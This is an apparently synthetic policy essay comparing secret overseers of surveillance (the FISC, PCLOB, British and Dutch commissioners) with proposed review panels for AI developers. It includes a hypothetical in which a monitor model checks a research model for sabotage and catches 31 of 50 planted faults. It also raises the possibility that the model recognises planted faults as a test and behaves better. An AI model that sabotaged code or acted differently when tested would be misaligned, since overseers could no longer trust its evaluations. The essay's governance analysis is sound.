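The USA Freedom Act of 2015 required the FISC to keep a list of at least five security-cleared outsiders. A judge must appoint one when a request raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. Most requests raise no such question, so appointments are rare. The courts' reports show a handful in most years and none in 2017.

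The advocates have had mixed results. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, argued that the FBI should not search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes as freely as it did. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed and approved the procedures, but ordered the government to report each time agents read an American's messages after such a search. In 2016 the court of review heard another advocate, Marc Zwillinger, on whether the government could collect digits people dial after a call connects. The court ruled for the government.

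The advocates' clearest success came in 2018, when Jeffress and Jonathan Cedarbaum helped persuade Judge Boasberg that the FBI's rules for searching for Americans were unlawful. They had proposed that agents write down their reasons before reading what a search found. The government appealed, and in 2019 the court of review upheld Boasberg on the FBI's failure to keep proper records of searches for Americans. The FBI's later requirement of written reasons closely follows the advocates' proposal. A judge working alone might have reached the same result, but the advocates gave Boasberg a response to the government's vigorous defense of its rules.

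An advocate who knows only what is in the file cannot supply a fact that the applicant has left out. No advocate took part in the four Carter Page applications, and one who had would not have known about Page's work with the CIA unless the FBI had opened its records. After that scandal, Boasberg appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to examine the FBI's planned reforms, and Kris advised that they did not go far enough. Republicans complained that Kris had earlier defended the FBI's handling of the case, so letting the judge choose the opposing side will not satisfy everyone who wants one.

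Margulies proposes a public advocate at the court, plus a team of senior officials who would review each request from scratch. He thinks that the FBI has long captured its supervisors through superior information and personal relationships, and that a second team with access to the files would address the information problem better than an advocate alone. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give the advocates a larger role and more access, but the bill never became law. In 2024 Congress made it normal practice to appoint an advocate in the yearly review of Section 702.

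The Dutch temporary law gave only ministers a right of appeal. Since July 2024 they have been able to challenge some of the TIB's refusals at the highest administrative court. In the one case the defence minister brought in 2025, the court annulled the refusal because the TIB had misunderstood the facts. That correction was useful, but the TIB reports that it now has to write much longer decisions when it refuses, and that appeals take up a lot of its staff's time. Because the TIB has only 17 staff and can be taken to court for refusing but not for approving, it has a reason to approve.

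### Publishing rulings

The 2015 law also requires intelligence officials to publish or summarise the FISC's significant opinions, but they have been slow to do so. They released the October 2018 opinion on the FBI's searches about a year after Boasberg wrote it, and the April 2022 opinion after 13 months, by which time the court had already approved the next year's surveillance. In 2024 Congress set a 180-day limit. Officials met it for the March 2025 opinion on the FBI's filter but missed it for the March 2026 ruling on the later filters.

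An opinion can change the debate even when it is released late. The one released in May 2023 gave critics of the searches a judge's description to quote while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702. The renewal passed the following April included new limits on the FBI, though the scandal over Page and years of lobbying also contributed.

The executive branch decides what to release and when, even when a ruling went against one of its own agencies. The ACLU asked the FISC to recognise a public right to its opinions, but the court and its court of review held that they had no power to hear the request. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, over the objection of two justices. The overdue 2026 ruling illustrates that a deadline is a weak safeguard when nobody outside can enforce it.

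### Secret access, public reports

The five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes, interview officials, and publish their conclusions with the secrets removed. The Board does not approve the programmes it reviews.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the phone-records programme and that the government should end it. The board found no threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been approving the programme for almost eight years. The board reached its legal conclusion 16 months before the appeals court in New York, after reading files that the plaintiffs there could not see.

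This is probably the best example of secret access increasing public challenge. A few months later, though, the same board found the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable. That gave the programme's supporters an independent endorsement, though the EFF called the report legally flawed. Nine years later, a 3–2 majority of the board recommended that the FISC approve the FBI's use of Americans' names as search terms. Congress did not follow the advice, and a House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212–212 tie. Because the board published its reasons and dissents, each side could test its conclusions whether or not they favoured the programme.

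The board has always been small. According to Just Security, it had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of whom was identified as a technologist, and it issued eight public reports and four follow-ups between its creation and 2024. All its members except the chair work part-time, and vacancies have often left it unable to act. One member criticised it for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA system for searching internet data.

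In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Two of them sued. Judge Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended his order that summer. The board's staff produced its 2026 report on Section 702. A president who dislikes a board's public reports can evidently remove its majority without changing the rules that let it publish.

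### Who picks and pays the reviewer

Governments control both the membership and budgets of their overseers. The British Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants that the commissioners check, also sets their funding. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office reports a cut of about 4% for 2025–26 and warns that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Its more polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, which could fine them or shut them down. Auditors depended on the factories for work. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half under new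 rules for two years:

1. Researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates in the air, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were honest only under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from who the auditors were.

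The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The auditors reported to the regulator, so the improvement did not depend on the public reading the reports. This experiment is the best evidence that confidential review can change conduct when the reviewer is independent and the regulator can punish. But the researchers changed four things together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

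AI developers are heading towards the older Gujarat system, because under the White House accord companies are to hire their own auditors. An auditor hoping to be rehired by one of perhaps five possible clients is in a worse position than one with hundreds of factories to choose from. Assigning auditors at random would be hard, because few groups can test the most advanced models. There is also no legal limit for "safe enough" to compare a reading with. Repeating measurements would be easier, since a second team could plant the same faults in a model's code and check whether it gets similar figures.

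### Findings without permission

An overseer can avoid lending its name to a project by never giving approvals, as METR does in its reviews. Charnock and colleagues mention a 2026 report, the first assessment of internal deployment across several companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR can publish its findings but cannot authorise anything, so a company that quotes them cannot claim METR's permission.

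A law could go further and forbid companies to describe a review as clearance, as American securities law has done since the 1930s. Regulators examine a company's documents before it sells shares and can block the sale, but the prospectus must state that they have not approved the investment and warn that "any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense". An AI panel could have a similar power to stop a deployment, without its failure to object counting as approval.

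Bank supervision is secret as well. American examiners give each bank a confidential rating, which the bank may not disclose even if it is excellent. Banks therefore can't answer critics by citing their examiners' approval, as critics of an AI panel fear developers would do. But the rule also keeps the public uninformed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors learned this only afterwards. The examiners had found many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time, and nobody else could press the bank to act because the warnings were secret.

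No one has tested how banning such claims affects public challenge for secret overseers of intelligence or AI. Even with a ban, people might infer that an overseer approved of anything it could have stopped but didn't.

### One request under six rules

A hypothetical developer has an unreleased model that writes most of its research code, and engineers check a fifth of the changes. The company asks a cleared panel for permission to stop checking, so that the model can choose experiments, run them and alter the training software with only a second model watching for sabotage. Reviewers plant 50 faults to test the second model, which catches 31, so the panel refuses. Six weeks later the company proposes a narrower plan, in which the model will run small experiments alone but engineers will check every change to the training software. The panel approves this for three months.

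If the panel published nothing, the company could announce that independent reviewers had approved its automated research. The table shows what each rule would add on its own.

| Rule | What the public would learn | What would stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Panel publishes refusals and reasons | It refused to end human review because the monitor missed too many faults, then accepted a narrower plan | The model's abilities and the monitor's design |
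| An advocate opposes the request | At most, that the panel heard one | The arguments and the evidence |
| Panel publishes significant rulings | Months later, how it interpreted "adequate monitoring" | Most technical evidence |
| A separate board reports on the whole industry | How many developers have cut human review, and whether the panel's conditions work | Probably which company did what |
| An independent fund assigns and pays reviewers | Who tested the monitor and who paid them | The test results |
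| Reviewers publish findings but approve nothing, and the company may not claim clearance | The monitor caught 31 of 50 planted faults | Which faults it missed |

The advocate and the independent fund would improve what the panel knows, but would do almost nothing for the public directly. An advocate could ask whether the model might recognise planted faults as a test and behave better because of it. A reviewer paid by the fund would not need the company's next contract, and so would have less reason to plant easy faults.

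The FISC's 180-day timetable for publishing rulings would be too slow, because by then the three-month approval would have expired and the company might have replaced the model. A short notice of the refusal, issued within days, would let reporters ask what had changed in six weeks and let the company's engineers compare the panel's conditions with what they see at work.

Under the last rule, the company itself would have to decide whether 31 out of 50 was good enough and defend that decision in its own name. Its first plan might then go ahead unless the panel kept the power to stop it.

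### Leaks and candour

Developers can object that publication would reveal secrets. An attacker would learn that the monitor is weak from the figure of 31 out of 50 alone.

Charnock and colleagues propose tiers of disclosure. The public gets high-level or redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators get the details through secure channels like those financial auditors already use. Some restricted facts can become public after a delay, and a company can give a percentage or a trend in place of exact computing figures. One of their four top-priority disclosures is the share of changes to the training software that a human expert reviews, along with the method of review. In the invented case, the public would learn that the company wanted to cut that share from 20% to zero, and this information wouldn't help anyone sabotage the code. The panel could withhold the monitor's score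 until the company had repaired the monitor, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

The other objection is that applicants will tell reviewers less if they expect it to be published. Charnock and colleagues concede that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, and suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep some reviews confidential. But that would put the most embarrassing findings in the secret tier, where legitimation does the most damage. They would also let developers decide, for now, what goes in which tier. A company could then classify the 20% figure as a trade secret and publish only a general statement of its commitment to oversight.

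Foreign overseers' experience offers some evidence on how candid agencies are. Canadian agencies know that the commissioner will publish his reasons, and they have given him and their ministers more detail in recent years. In Britain, reported errors by the intelligence agencies rose in 2024, and the commissioner saw a healthy culture of self-reporting, though the agencies may have made more mistakes. Legal duties to disclose do not always work. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the British commissioner certain documents, the first refusal of its kind by any public authority, and the commissioner obtained them only in September 2024, after a challenge.

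These agencies cannot use their powers without applying to the overseer, so they must accept the publicity. A developer under a voluntary scheme such as the federal framework can decline to take part. The fear that publicity will make developers less candid is therefore a stronger reason to make review compulsory, with penalties for omissions, than to keep the results of a voluntary review secret.
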